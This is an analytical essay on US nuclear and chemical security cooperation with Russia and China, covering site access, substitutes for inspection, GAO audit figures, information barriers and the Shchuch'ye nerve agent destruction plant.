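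The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who first came to Los Alamos in 1978. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, to visit Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. Agnew's hosts asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without a code. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it, a decision Agnew thought short-sighted.

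In June 1990, a year after the killings around Tiananmen Square, five Americans visited Lop Nur and several other sites of the Chinese weapons programme, including its institute at Mianyang in Sichuan. Hecker calls the access "extraordinary". The hosts knew that only two of the visitors were full-fledged weapons scientists from Los Alamos and that the other three had links to American intelligence analysis.

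No American aid programme had paid for this visit, and the Chinese government could have refused it. Americans could therefore get into a weapons site for the first time without a donor's money or a weak state. Trust, after 12 years of contacts, is one possible explanation. Another is that the Chinese wanted to learn. They had a national policy of studying foreign science and had asked Agnew many questions about Los Alamos and American weapons. Letting in three people with intelligence connections looks more like a calculated exchange than simple friendship.

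It was not a strict exchange, though. When Chinese weapons officials came to the United States in February 1994, they asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the 1990 visit, and the Energy Department refused. China invited Hecker anyway. He and four colleagues spent the first week of October there visiting laboratories, including some hidden in the hills around Mianyang. He later learned that his hosts' organisation had carried out a nuclear test that week.

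Yang had advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". The head of the Chinese weapons academy could approve foreign visits and scientific collaborations himself, but only if no foreign government officials were involved. The laboratories had worked similarly in Russia, where scientists agreed on a project before the ministries took notice. China allowed this direct contact between scientists by design, whereas in Russia it is often attributed to the chaos in Moscow.

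Washington took a different view of the China work. The State Department approved a laboratory exchange in July 1994 but at first limited it to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards. A group from six government bodies oversaw the exchange, worried about spying and about Chinese links to missile and nuclear programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The programme grew as the Energy Department brought in its other laboratories and China added its civilian institutes, but Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

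The exchange still produced five major workshops in its first two years and a week-long demonstration of security equipment in Beijing in June 1998. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute, hosted the demonstration. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the cooperation collapsed. Official contact on nuclear security later resumed for a time, and the two countries opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026) says that strategic competition has since derailed the official work, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

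Hecker's account supports Ding's view that specialists need close ties, but it explains the failure differently. He says the scientists got on well, but their own governments, above all the American one, limited what they could do. Hecker is not neutral, since he believes his laboratory was treated unfairly in the spying scandal. But the timing supports his account, because Washington had narrowed the programme well before the Cox committee existed. Good relations between scientists could open a site for a week, but could not sustain a programme after a government had turned against it.

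### Whether the easy sites came first

All these comparisons have a simpler possible explanation, the "low-hanging fruit" hypothesis, which holds that by the late 1990s the Americans had already seen every place Russia was willing to show them, and that trust had not declined.

Besides the early start at Arzamas-16 and the navy's record, Talmadge cites where the work slowed as evidence against the view that difficulty was the problem. If it had been, cooperation should have continued smoothly at easy civilian sites after 1997 and stalled only at the hard ones. She finds that cooperation became less effective at both.

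GAO's list of finished sites gives her some support. Eleven civilian sites were complete by November 1998, and none followed in the next two years. The six sites completed in 1999 and 2000 all belonged to the navy or the icebreaker fleet.

But the same list also fits the hypothesis she rejects, because the smaller sites were generally finished first. None of the 11 finished civilian sites had more than five buildings, while most of the unfinished ones were larger, such as the institute at Obninsk with 12 buildings and Elektrostal with 11.

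Inside the sites, the scientists seem to have begun with the easier buildings, although they had not begun with the easiest cities. At Sarov, Americans had helped to install security systems in only five of 40 buildings by 2001. Where they could not go in, they sometimes handed over the equipment for Russian staff to fit. The department's own reviewers thought the risk of theft there remained high. At the serial production plants, Americans had helped in none of the 12 buildings. The navy also opened its fuel stores before it asked for help with its warheads, and then kept most of the warhead sites closed.

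### What would decide between the explanations

The navy differed from Minatom in too many ways for the comparison to show why the navy was more open. It worked with a stable American team, but it also had political autonomy, a trusted intermediary, a small budget that attracted little attention, and several thefts of its own fuel to worry about. Talmadge's doubts about the thefts are fair, but thefts may have mattered more to an organisation that was free to act on them. The stable team may even have resulted from the navy's openness, since a partner that wants the work to succeed has good reason to insist on keeping the same people.

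With so few cases, it is easy to find an explanation that fits them all. The uranium sale combined a large payment with reciprocal visits, so we cannot tell from it which of the two led to access. The Chinese case shows that visits of a few days are possible without aid, but not whether crews could have returned for years to install alarms without it.

Of the factors that the record lets us compare, what a building contained seems to have mattered most to access. This fits the difference between fuel and warheads in the navy, and between civilian sites and the weapons complex. The state's weakness helps explain why Mikhailov could act so freely in the early 1990s, but not why Americans were still at Novouralsk in 2005. Money kept long projects going and gave Russian managers a reason to want them. Trust led to the first proposals and made each side willing to accept less proof than it would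 have liked. These conclusions are uncertain, and the figures are also consistent with giving trust more weight.

Better records could settle more of this question. GAO published totals by type of site, but researchers would need to know, for each building, what it held, which agency controlled it, when Americans first asked to enter, who asked, what they offered, and what answer they got. They could then compare buildings that held similar material but were controlled by different agencies.

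The Energy Department also created something close to an experiment after 1997. When a laboratory resisted its new rules, headquarters sometimes gave that laboratory's work in Russia to another one. If access had depended on trust between particular people, it should have worsened soon after the change at the sites that lost their American team, and held up better at similar sites that kept theirs. If it had depended on how sensitive the site was, changing the team should have made little difference after accounting for the type of building.

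Russian records would help even more. Internal papers from Minatom and the FSB could show whether officials discussed the money, the people or the secrets in the building when they approved or refused requests. Refusals would be especially informative. A file showing that the FSB refused a well-funded request from a trusted team because of what the room contained would be stronger evidence than another memoir by someone who was granted access.

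## Whether a donor can check work in buildings it may not enter

Some buildings in the Russian weapons complex stayed closed to Americans even when relations were good. The Energy Department therefore had to decide whether to pay for locks and alarms that its staff would never see. Many of its managers, and the auditors who reported to Congress, thought it could not rely on such work, because a Russian crew might install the equipment badly, put it in the wrong room or leave it in its crates, and the department would still count the building as secure. Laboratory staff, whose view Talmadge largely shares, thought that photographs, records and signed statements were proof enough. They argued that while Washington held out for entry, tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium stayed behind the old fences.

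The auditors and the laboratories disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. The auditors wanted to know whether the money had bought what the contract promised, while the laboratories wanted to know whether the building had become harder to rob. An alarm that no American had seen would not satisfy the auditors, even though it might stop a thief.

### What the assurances were

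The laboratories called their substitutes for entry "assurances". American and Russian scientists agreed on the general idea in 1995 after fairly short talks. Applying it to the most sensitive buildings at the weapons laboratories in Sarov and Snezhinsk took much more effort, because the leaders of each project team first had to trust each other. They eventually settled the details, and work began in some of those buildings.

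The standard items on the original list were certificates from Russian officials, technical reports from Russian institutes, and photographs and videotape of the equipment in use. The teams could add other items for a particular site. Later American documents mention several more.

| Assurance | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate signed by a site official | Someone has taken responsibility for the work | The official may want the payment |
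| Technical report from a Russian institute | How the system works and what the installers did | The institute may answer to the same ministry |
| Photographs and videotape, before and after | The equipment exists and somebody has installed it | Which building it is in, and whether it still works a year later |
| Plans, documents and talks with staff | The layout and the likely routes for a thief | Rooms that secrecy rules keep off the plans |
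| Comparison with similar American plants | What kinds of material are probably inside | Anything unusual about the Russian plant |
| Operating data from the equipment | Whether it is running, and when it fails | Whether guards respond to an alarm |
| A visit by one member of the American team | Most of what a full team would see | Anything outside that person's expertise |
| Remote video | What happens in front of the camera | Everything else |

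Operating data are probably the hardest of these to fake for long, because a working detector has faults and false alarms at irregular times. GAO reported that the department paid Russian staff at some sites for information on how often the portal monitors ran and whether faults had shut them down.

Assurances worked best for checking that equipment was in place and in use. The department also wanted entry to confirm what material a building held and to design protection to suit it, and assurances helped less with those tasks. The laboratories answered that Russian experts already knew the material and could design the system themselves. That was reasonable as long as the Russians worried as much as the Americans did about theft by Russian staff.

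The laboratories also wanted to use assurances at the four serial production plants, which Russian officials had removed from the joint plan in 1995. In the winter of 1997–98, the Energy Department and Minatom committed in writing to a system of assurances for the plants. The department had requested extra money for the work in its fiscal year 1998 budget, but the work did not begin.

### The survey team and the 1999 ultimatum

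In 1998, as headquarters took control of the programme from the laboratories, the department wrote standard guidelines for every site in Russia and set up a Technical Survey Team to judge projects against them. Talmadge writes that the team dismissed assurances altogether. Managers argued that the team could not review work at places it could not enter. The team also tended to rate projects lower where Americans had seen little.

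The team consisted of eight experts from the national laboratories, although her account makes this sound like a quarrel between scientists and bureaucrats. According to GAO, they read project documents and questioned the American project teams, but generally did not visit the Russian sites. They too were mostly judging buildings they had not seen, though their documents came from American colleagues. *Building a Genuine U.S.-Russian Partnership for Nuclear Security*, a paper calling for a more equal partnership, criticizes the American team evaluating each project for having no Russian members and taking little advice from Russians.

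The team's findings give some support to each camp. By September 2000 it had reviewed 30 of the 40 sites and concluded that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22. At two it was too early to tell, and at six the work had achieved little or nothing. Lack of entry explains the failures at Sarov and Elektrostal, and at Seversk the Americans had not checked what material they were protecting. But the work was also poor at three civilian institutes, even though Americans could enter most civilian buildings. At the Petersburg Nuclear Physics Institute and the Bochvar Institute, the project teams had put the equipment around the edge of the site when it should have been close to the material. At the third, in Lytkarino, the strengthened doors were useless and needed replacing.

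At one site, the department had supplied heavy metal containers that staff could bolt to the floor. When GAO auditors visited, they found some of them empty because the site was still keeping its material in old containers that gave less protection. A photograph of the new containers and a certificate of their delivery would both have been accurate, but neither would have revealed that problem.

In September 1999 the department's inspector general reported that the lack of access to the buildings made it harder to be sure that upgrades were justified, properly installed and maintained. The same report listed other ways to judge the work, including most of those in the table, but according to Talmadge some officials focused only on the criticism. The department then told Russia that it would sign no new contracts at Sarov, Snezhinsk or the four serial production plants unless Russia allowed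 greater access.

Talmadge says the ultimatum came a few months after the report, but GAO dates the suspension of new work to September 1999, the month the report came out. Officials may therefore have used the report to justify a decision they had already made.

In October 1999 the two governments signed an agreement, negotiated over the summer, that explicitly accepted assurances where Russian law kept Americans out. But the department did not apply it and kept the embargo in place. In *Renewing the Partnership*, Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo (2000) objected that the United States had cut off the work after signing agreements on how to do it without entry. They called their chapter on the dispute a case study of "how not to maintain a partnership". Talmadge takes much of her account from their report.

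The department GAO describes was less rigid, at least on paper. In January 2000 it told project teams that entry was still the preferred method, but that they could propose substitutes if the site agreed and headquarters approved. The contract would list the assurances, and the department would pay only after receiving them. This was a sensible compromise because it gave the Russian site a financial reason to produce good evidence. But 13 months later the department was still testing the idea at Sarov and Snezhinsk and had concluded no agreements under the new rules.

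The embargo also hurt the Russians who had argued for cooperation. They had negotiated assurances with the Americans and defended those assurances in Moscow, and Washington had now gone back on the deal. Talmadge thinks the embargo confirmed the security services' suspicion that the Americans had wanted intelligence all along.

### The 2001 access agreement

In September 2001 the department and Minatom signed a new access agreement, which covered only which officials could visit, how many times and for how long. The following April the department wrongly predicted that the agreement would let it start work in several closed buildings. American and Russian officials told GAO that the agreement had done little to open new buildings and had in some cases reduced access. When GAO staff asked to visit two sites in July 2002, Minatom refused because their names were not on the agreed list.

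By January 2003 Americans still could not enter 98 of the 133 buildings in the weapons complex, or 74 per cent, almost the same share as two years earlier. Russian officials there told GAO they were very unlikely ever to open the most sensitive areas. Congress had given the programme an extra $150 million after the attacks of September 2001, but the department could not spend much of its budget on closed buildings. The share of its spending that went on securing buildings fell from 72 per cent in 1993–2000 to 43 per cent in 2001–02. The rest went on transport, guards' equipment, regulations and upkeep.

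At one building in Snezhinsk, for example, the department had spent about $1 million on a full set of upgrades without any American ever going in. It could not confirm that the equipment was in place, though GAO reported no sign that anything was missing. An official said the department would not have approved the project under its current policy.

The ultimatum may have worked at one civilian site, where the department had also suspended work in 1999 for lack of access. Talks resumed in 2001, Russia let the Americans in, and they expected to start work in early 2003. GAO did not name the site, but it was probably Elektrostal, a fuel plant where the department had refused new contracts until it could enter the buildings with HEU. If so, withholding money helped there but not at the plants that handled warheads.

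### What the figures for 2001, 2003 and 2007 show

The Energy Department supplied the figures below to GAO for its reports of 2001, 2003 and 2007.

| | February 2001 | January 2003 | September 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished buildings in the weapons complex | 9 of 127 | 14 of 133 | 41 of 124 |
| Finished buildings at civilian and naval fuel sites | 72 of 125 | 85 of 110 | 68 of 71 |
| Tonnes of weapons-usable material under improved protection | 192 | 228 | About 300, some of it outside Russia |

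The department changed how it counted buildings between the reports, since the number of finished civilian and naval buildings could not otherwise have fallen from 85 to 68. At the naval fuel sites, 21 of 36 buildings were finished in 2001 and 21 of 21 in 2006, so the completion rate reached 100 percent because the list got shorter. In the weapons complex, the department sometimes counted separate storage areas within one large building as several buildings.

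The department also counted buildings as "secured" before their upgrades were complete. It told Congress that it had secured 175 buildings, including 92 in the weapons complex. GAO pointed out in 2007 that 51 of those 92 had received only the first stage of work, which meant bricked-up windows, better locks and a rule that two people must be present when anyone handles material. The second stage added sensors, cameras and computerised accounts of the material, along with most of the protection against theft by staff, which the department considered the greatest danger. GAO later recorded that the department changed its reporting in May 2007 to make the difference between the stages clear.

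Even so, work in the weapons complex clearly sped up after 2003, partly because the department finally made more use of substitutes for entry. The department and Rosatom, the agency that replaced Minatom in 2004, worked out methods such as remote video, and work went ahead in buildings that had been off limits. This supports the laboratories' view that insisting on entry had delayed the work by several years. But the department's officials said that by then they could enter almost all the buildings in a joint plan signed in June 2005, so better access must account for some of the progress. GAO could not check any of this in person, because Rosatom refused to let GAO auditors into any site it controlled.

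Entry mattered more for checking upkeep than for checking installation. The department finished its work at one facility in 1998, but Russia kept department officials out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in such poor condition that the department had to spend about $800,000 repairing it. Regular operating data would probably have revealed the problem earlier, but only if site staff had been willing to report their own neglect.

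### The two plants that stayed closed

The joint plan left out two of the serial production plants. The department believed they held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material in many buildings, which would make them the largest gap in the programme.

American officials first tried reciprocity. In November 2004 they showed senior Russian officials some of the most sensitive sites in the American weapons complex, including the Pantex warhead plant, but Rosatom would not show them the two equivalent plants in Russia. The Americans then offered to help secure the plants without entering them. Rosatom rejected that too, and said it did not want to cooperate on nuclear security there at all.

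This refusal is awkward for both camps, because demanding entry had failed and by 2007 dropping the demand failed too. The laboratories could reply that Minatom had accepted assurances for all four plants in 1997–98, when it was poorer and the FSB was weaker, and that Washington had wasted the chance. This seems plausible, though nobody can tell whether the security officers at the plants would have honored the written agreement.

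GAO later found that the department had made considerable progress at Russia's warhead and material sites. But the department had not finished all the planned upgrades when cooperation ended in late 2014, according to HSToday, a homeland security trade publication.

### Fences for warhead stores

The Defense Department faced a similar problem at Russia's warhead storage sites. It began discussing their security with the Russian Ministry of Defence in 1995. The ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which looks after nuclear warheads, would not say how many sites there were or where they were, but it said it needed 123 kilometres of fencing for 52 locations.

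The Defense Department bought the fencing, a triple line with sensors, and began delivering it in late 1997. Russia had agreed to install it at its own expense. By the spring of 2002 the ministry reported installing 42 kilometres, but did not say at which sites. The United States estimated that installation would cost about $1 million per kilometre, or about $81 million for the remaining 81 kilometres. The ministry did not have the money, and the Defense Department would not pay for work it could not inspect.

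Harold Smith, an American specialist on the programme, wrote in *Consolidating Threat Reduction* that American procurement rules barred the department from paying for better storage unless its specialists could visit the stores, and that the Kremlin did not want them there. Officers of the 12th Main Directorate told the Americans that Russian law forbade such visits, but gave only obscure answers when asked which law. American lawyers thought the Russians might be right about their law, but that the 1992 umbrella agreement could be read as allowing entry.

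Smith had some sympathy for the commander of a warhead storage site. The commander belonged to an elite corps that had guarded warheads successfully for half a century. He lacked support from his superiors, and was instead to receive foreign experts whose job was to find faults that his superiors would then hear about.

The Americans wanted to see the perimeters, gates and guard posts, where they would install most of the equipment. They did not ask to enter the bunkers that held the warheads, because they planned to do very little there. Even this limited access was sensitive, because the location and defences of a warhead store are also secret.

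In April 2002 the Russian prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, quietly overruled the objections. He opened four warhead storage sites, later six, and allowed three inspections at each, limited to the areas where the United States was paying for the work. Smith guessed that Kasyanov, a former finance minister, expected a small concession on warheads to help in economic bargaining with Washington. Kasyanov did grant almost exactly the minimum that the American rules required.

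The work was still delayed because the United States had refused to certify Russia that year, which halted new contracts. In September 2002 the Defense Department signed an $83 million contract for eight storage sites, and in February 2003 it reached an access agreement with the Russian ministry.

The Energy Department had moved faster by working with the Russian navy. By January 2003 it had improved security at 33 of 36 naval warhead sites, nine of which its staff had never visited. American officials suggested that the navy may have been more comfortable with civilian experts than the 12th Main Directorate was with American military personnel, or that Russian law may have treated the directorate's long-term stores as more sensitive. New American guidelines in January 2003 limited the naval work by ruling out further help at most bases with deployed weapons, in case better security also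 made Russian forces more capable.

By September 2006 the Energy Department had finished work at 50 warhead sites and the Defense Department at 12. They planned to secure another 35 by the end of 2008. The work was needed, since Russia was the only country whose authorities had confirmed that terrorists were scouting warhead stores, according to NTI's *Securing the Bomb 2007*. The Russian ministry had let Americans into 44 permanent stores to install equipment, but the departments had no agreement on return visits and had to negotiate again to check that the equipment was maintained and still worked.

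### The storage facility at Mayak

One way around the problem is to construct a new building, which Americans can inspect before anything secret goes inside. The Energy Department proposed new central storage facilities at several closed sites partly for this reason. The Defense Department had already started building one at Mayak, a fortified facility for plutonium from dismantled warheads, which cost the United States more than $300 million.

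GAO's staff toured the unfinished storage building in July 2002, but on the same trip Minatom refused to let them into the older weapons complex at Mayak. The new building was open to them because the United States was paying for it and it was empty.

The two sides disagreed about what would go into the store. The United States had justified paying for it on the grounds that it would help Russia take warheads apart, so American officials wanted to confirm that the plutonium came from warheads. The umbrella agreement gave them the right to examine the building but not the Russian plutonium inside it. Russia also planned to recast the warhead parts into plain shapes before packing them, which would hide the design of the weapons but also remove the most obvious evidence that the metal had been in one. To prove where the metal came from, Americans would have had to follow it from the serial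 production plants, which were closed to them.

American negotiators therefore concentrated on measurements at the store itself, which could at least show that the plutonium was weapons-grade. Russia classified the exact composition of its weapons plutonium and worried that the measurements would reveal it. The builders finished the store in December 2003. Russia began loading it in July 2006, while the two governments were still arguing about the measurements.

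### A yes or no answer about a secret object

Scientists in both countries had been working on a technical answer, the information barrier. This device measures the radiation from a sealed container and analyses it on a computer in a shielded case. The people outside see only a green or a red lamp.

Suppose the two governments agree in advance that a container passes if it meets two conditions. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1, because plutonium made for weapons contains little plutonium-240, and there must be more than 2 kilograms of plutonium in all. Russian staff place a container in the device, which then works through these steps:

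1. A detector compares the gamma rays from the two kinds of plutonium. The computer calculates a ratio of 0.06, which is below the limit.
2. A second detector counts neutrons, most of which come from plutonium-240. The count corresponds to 0.24 kilograms of it.
3. The computer divides 0.24 by 0.06 and gets 4 kilograms of plutonium-239. Adding the plutonium-240 gives 4.24 kilograms, which is above the limit.
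4. The green lamp comes on, and the computer erases the figures.

The American inspector learns that the container passed, but not that it held 4.24 kilograms or that the ratio was 0.06. A container with 2.5 kilograms of the same plutonium would also light the green lamp. Plutonium from a power station's used fuel, with a ratio of perhaps 0.4, would light the red one. The limits have to stay fixed, because an inspector who could repeat the test with limits of 3, 4 and 5 kilograms could soon estimate the mass closely.

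The harder problem is trusting the device. Russian security officers would want to be sure it had no hidden recorder, while the Americans would want to be sure the lamp did not turn green for every object. Each side can test the device on plutonium whose composition is not secret. The builders can also make several identical copies, so that inspectors can take apart one chosen at random while another is used. But once a device has measured a secret object, the host will not want foreigners to take it home to examine.

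Los Alamos demonstrated a working information barrier to Russian visitors in August 2000, as part of the research for the Trilateral Initiative. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran that project from 1996 to 2002 so that the agency could check plutonium the two countries no longer needed for weapons. The weapons laboratory at Sarov built its own version of the barrier with American help and demonstrated it in 2009.

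Neither device went into regular use. The Trilateral Initiative ended without a legal agreement obliging either country to submit plutonium for checking, so the devices had nothing to measure. They would also have settled only part of the argument at Mayak, because a green lamp could not show whether plutonium came from a dismantled warhead or had been in storage since it was made. The United States had little left to bargain with there, because it had already paid for the storage facility and Russia had been filling it for almost three years when the Sarov device was ready.

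## What access to chemical weapons sites did and did not settle

Russia was more open with its chemical weapons than with its nuclear warheads. It let Americans into two depots to put up fences and sensors, and let an American company manage construction of a plant to destroy nerve agent at Shchuch'ye, in western Siberia. In 2003 Defense Department officials told GAO that they could get the information they needed for the work at the depots. But the department doubted that Russia had declared all its chemical weapons, and access to the declared weapons did little to resolve that doubt.

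### The declared stockpile

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Russia signed in 1993 and ratified in 1997, bans chemical weapons. It gave members until 2007 to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension to 2012. Each member must declare what it has, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to the declared sites.

Russia declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stockpile in the world. Some American accounts give 44,000, the same amount in short tons. About 32,500 tonnes were nerve agents such as sarin, soman and a Russian form of VX, which kill quickly by disrupting nerve signals. The rest were blister agents such as mustard gas and lewisite, which burn the skin and can kill if inhaled. The table combines the tonnages that Russia reported in 1996, which Harahan reproduces, with GAO's description of the weapons.

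| Depot | Main type of agent | Form | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shchuch'ye | Nerve | Small artillery shells | 5,457 |
| Kizner | Nerve | Small artillery shells | 5,745 |
| Pochep | Nerve | Aircraft bombs | 7,489 |
| Maradykovsky | Nerve | Aircraft bombs | 6,890 |
| Leonidovka | Nerve | Aircraft bombs | 6,885 |
| Kambarka | Blister | Bulk containers | 6,349 |
| Gorny | Blister | Bulk containers | 1,142 |

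Shchuch'ye had about a seventh of Russia's chemical weapons stockpile, but its weapons were among the easiest to steal. It stored nearly two million shells and warheads in wood and metal sheds. The Arms Control Association's *Russia’s New Plan For Chemical Weapons Destruction* says the site had limited protection and poorly paid guards, and repeats Senator Lugar's warning that a thief could carry out three of the smaller shells in a briefcase. Nobody had reported a theft of chemical weapons, although insiders had helped to steal conventional weapons from other Russian bases.

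### Testing the process and choosing the site

Even before the Soviet Union collapsed, its officials showed visitors to the Shikhany proving ground how they destroyed chemical weapons, demonstrating a mobile destruction unit on a 250-kilogram bomb filled with sarin, according to a Conference on Disarmament document. The officials had chosen the bomb and the place, so the visitors learned how the unit worked but not how many such bombs there were.

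The United States agreed in July 1992 to spend $25 million on helping Russia destroy its chemical weapons, but little happened for several years while Russian agencies fought over who was in charge. The Russians also wanted to use a two-step method that no country had tried on an industrial scale. A chemical would neutralise the nerve agent, and the plant would then mix the result with bitumen to make solid blocks for burial in bunkers. The American army planned to burn its own stockpile in sealed incinerators.

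Harold Smith, then the assistant defense secretary responsible for the work, would not pay for a plant until both sides had tested the Russian method. After experts met in January 1995, scientists from the two countries tested it together on weapons-grade agent, first at Edgewood in Maryland and then at a military college in Saratov. The method worked in the laboratory. Later tests on Russian VX showed that the waste could catch fire at too low a temperature, and Russian engineers changed the neutralising chemical to correct this.

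These tests gave the Americans first-hand knowledge of Russian nerve agents and showed the Russians a flaw in their process. The Americans had less influence over where the work would take place. They offered to deliver incinerators to the depots so that burning could start almost at once, but Russia refused. They then proposed starting with missiles that carried long-lasting nerve agents, and later asked for a site that already had power, water, roads and skilled workers. General Stanislav Petrov, who commanded Russia's chemical troops, turned down both ideas and insisted on Shchuch'ye. Smith later said Russia had rejected the American position "in toto". The two governments signed an agreement for the plant in July 1996.

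### What Americans saw at Shchuch'ye

The design stage required the most sensitive information. Parsons, the American contractor, had to plan machines that would drill into each type of shell and drain it safely, so it needed detailed specifications of the weapons. Russia was slow to provide them. According to GAO, the Americans did not have enough information to complete the preliminary design until the end of January 1999. The design was finished in February, ten months late, partly because of the problem with the VX waste and a delay in getting Russian permits. At that point, the Defense Department expected the plant to cost about $750 million and open in 2006.

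The Americans had now seen data about the weapons themselves, a kind of data that Russia rarely shared about its nuclear warheads. But they got it because they needed it to destroy those shells. They had no comparable reason to ask about a weapon that Russia did not plan to destroy at the plant.

Construction began in the spring of 2003, and outsiders could easily follow it. When GAO's staff visited that November, the site was mostly concrete foundations. Two years later they found a finished fire station, warehouse and workers' camp, and the outer structure of Building 101, where the shells would be drained. By February 2006 the plant was about 40 per cent complete, though it was scheduled to be more than 52 per cent complete.

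Russia had allowed only ten Americans to work at the Mayak storage facility. At Shchuch'ye, the recurring complaint was visas. Most American staff got visas for only six months and had to leave the country to renew them. This travel had cost about $3 million by November 2005. Many of the contractor's foreign employees also disliked living somewhere so remote and left after their first tour.

Even with good access to the site, the Americans could not tell what the project would cost. A senior executive of the main Russian construction firm embezzled millions of dollars in 2003, but the Americans found out only in 2005, when the firm went bankrupt. The only remaining bidder to finish Building 101 asked for $310 million, while the Defense Department had budgeted $71 million. GAO reported in 2006 that the delay was costing the department more than $3 million a month. Parsons's cost-tracking system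 had also missed almost $29 million of spending over five months.

They knew less about Building 101A, a nearly identical building next door that Russia was paying for. They visited it and received monthly reports, but the Russian schedules listed so few tasks that it was hard to tell how far the work had progressed. The plant depended on both buildings being ready for testing at about the same time.

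In May 2007 the two governments gave a Russian agency responsibility for awarding contracts and managing the remaining construction. The Americans, who had been running the project, would now only confirm that work was finished and pay the invoices after a Russian firm had reviewed them. But by then they had the designs and had supervised years of construction.

### How much agent the plant destroyed

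The plant began operating in March 2009. By September 2011 it had destroyed more than 2,365 tonnes of nerve agent, according to the Congressional Research Service. In their 2014 foreword to Harahan's history, Nunn and Lugar credit the whole programme with destroying more than 1.67 million chemical munitions and neutralising more than 4,129 tonnes of chemical weapons in the former Soviet Union. The tonnage equals about a tenth of what Russia declared.

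The United States should share the credit with Russia and other countries. In June 2005 a Russian official said that the United States was providing 43 per cent of the funding for the Shchuch'ye complex, Russia 45 per cent and other countries 12 per cent. German money and engineers had also helped Russia to build the plants at Gorny and Kambarka, where it destroyed its first blister agents. By March 2006, before Shchuch'ye opened, these two plants had destroyed about 3 per cent of the stockpile.

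The figure of a tenth of the tonnage also understates what the Americans gained. Defense Department officials considered the small shells at Shchuch'ye and Kizner the greatest threat in the stockpile, because one person could carry some of them. NTI quotes Nunn as saying that a single shell at Shchuch'ye held tens of thousands of lethal doses. By 2006, however, Russia was giving priority to large bombs, which each contained more agent and so would help it meet treaty deadlines measured in tonnes. Without American money, the shells at Shchuch'ye might well have been among the last weapons destroyed. Destroying them made it impossible for anyone to steal them, whether or not Russia had other weapons it had not declared.

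### Fences, a laboratory and two old factories

The United States also paid for better security at Shchuch'ye and Kizner, the two depots with small shells. Between November 2001 and February 2002, contractors put sensors and fences around 31 storage buildings, at $220,000 per depot. The fences were only about three feet high because their main purpose was to keep animals from setting off the sensors. Larger perimeter fences, lights and cameras followed, within a total budget of $20 million.

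GAO's auditors visited both depots in July 2002 and saw the new equipment around individual buildings and parts of the perimeter. They criticised how little the project covered. The other three nerve agent depots, which held 65 per cent of Russia's nerve agent, would get no American help, and nothing at any depot would stop theft by staff. The Defense Department declined to extend the work. The head of the Russian Munitions Agency did not object to more fences, but he wanted the money spent on the destruction plant because he thought the weapons would be secure only once they were destroyed.

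Two other projects gave Americans more access to Russia's chemical weapons complex. Under a 1998 agreement, contractors decontaminated and dismantled equipment at former production plants in Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk, after the OPCW had approved Russia's plans. The United States also equipped a central laboratory in Moscow and three mobile ones so that Russian scientists could monitor chemical agents at the depots and destruction plants. Such laboratories can identify what is in a sample, but the Russian scientists who ran the central one decided which samples to test.

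### The conditions Congress set

Congress at first worried more about money than about the declaration. Some House members thought the old shells were an environmental problem for Russia and not much of a threat to the United States. In 1999 GAO warned that Russia probably could not afford the four other plants it would need to destroy the rest of its nerve agent. Congress then banned construction spending at Shchuch'ye for fiscal years 2000 and 2001, and gave the Defense Department $20 million for depot security instead.

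Funding resumed in 2002 with conditions. The president had to certify that:

- Russia would spend at least $25 million a year on helping to build and run the plant;
- Russia would destroy all its remaining nerve agent;
- other countries would contribute to the plant;
- Russia was forthcoming with information about its stockpile.

The administration asked for $133.6 million for 2003, but the final bill limited the project to $50 million. The administration could spend the rest on destroying chemical weapons only if Russia gave a "full and accurate" disclosure of its stockpile. Doubts about Russia's declaration had also contributed to the administration's wider refusal to certify Russia in 2002.

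The conditions about money may have worked. President Putin gave the chemical programme to a new civilian-led agency in 2001, and the finance ministry set aside $25 million a year for Russian projects at Shchuch'ye, the same figure Congress used. By December 2003 six other countries had contributed $69 million. Putin also had his own reasons to act, since Russia had already missed its first treaty deadline, and a 2002 G8 agreement brought in much of the foreign support. Still, Russia could meet these conditions, and Congress could check whether it had.

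The condition about disclosure was much harder to meet. Russia could provide more documents, but they could not prove that it had nothing else. American staff at Shchuch'ye could count the shells there without learning whether another depot existed. Congress gave the president a one-year power to waive the conditions, then kept extending it, eventually through 2011. The plant went ahead although it was still unclear whether Russia had disclosed everything.

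The waiver gave up some pressure on Russia, but refusing it would have left nearly two million shells in their sheds to punish Russia for weapons that might not exist. The earlier ban had already delayed the start of construction from March 2001 to March 2003, which would account for about two years of the plant's three-year delay in opening. By 2003 the estimated cost had risen above $1 billion, though changes in the project's requirements also contributed.

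### The agents missing from the declaration

Defense Department officials thought they had good access to the depots because Russia had already declared the stockpile and OPCW inspectors regularly visited it. An American visitor would therefore learn little that Russia had not already disclosed. Such visits were also a poor test of the declaration, because they could reveal a false figure for a declared depot but not a depot or laboratory that Russia had left out.

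The agents that GAO listed at the seven depots did not include any Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The United States had some warning about them, because Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, revealed the programme publicly in 1992, before Russia signed the convention. He had worked at the State Scientific Research Institute for Organic Chemistry and Technology in Moscow, whose scientists later tested the destruction process with the Americans. That close work on declared agents did not establish what else the institute's chemists had made.

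In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile. Six months later somebody used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok and blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. According to *organization for the prohibition of chemical weapons*, a collection of PBS News reports, the head of the OPCW rejected a Russian claim that a second agent was involved.

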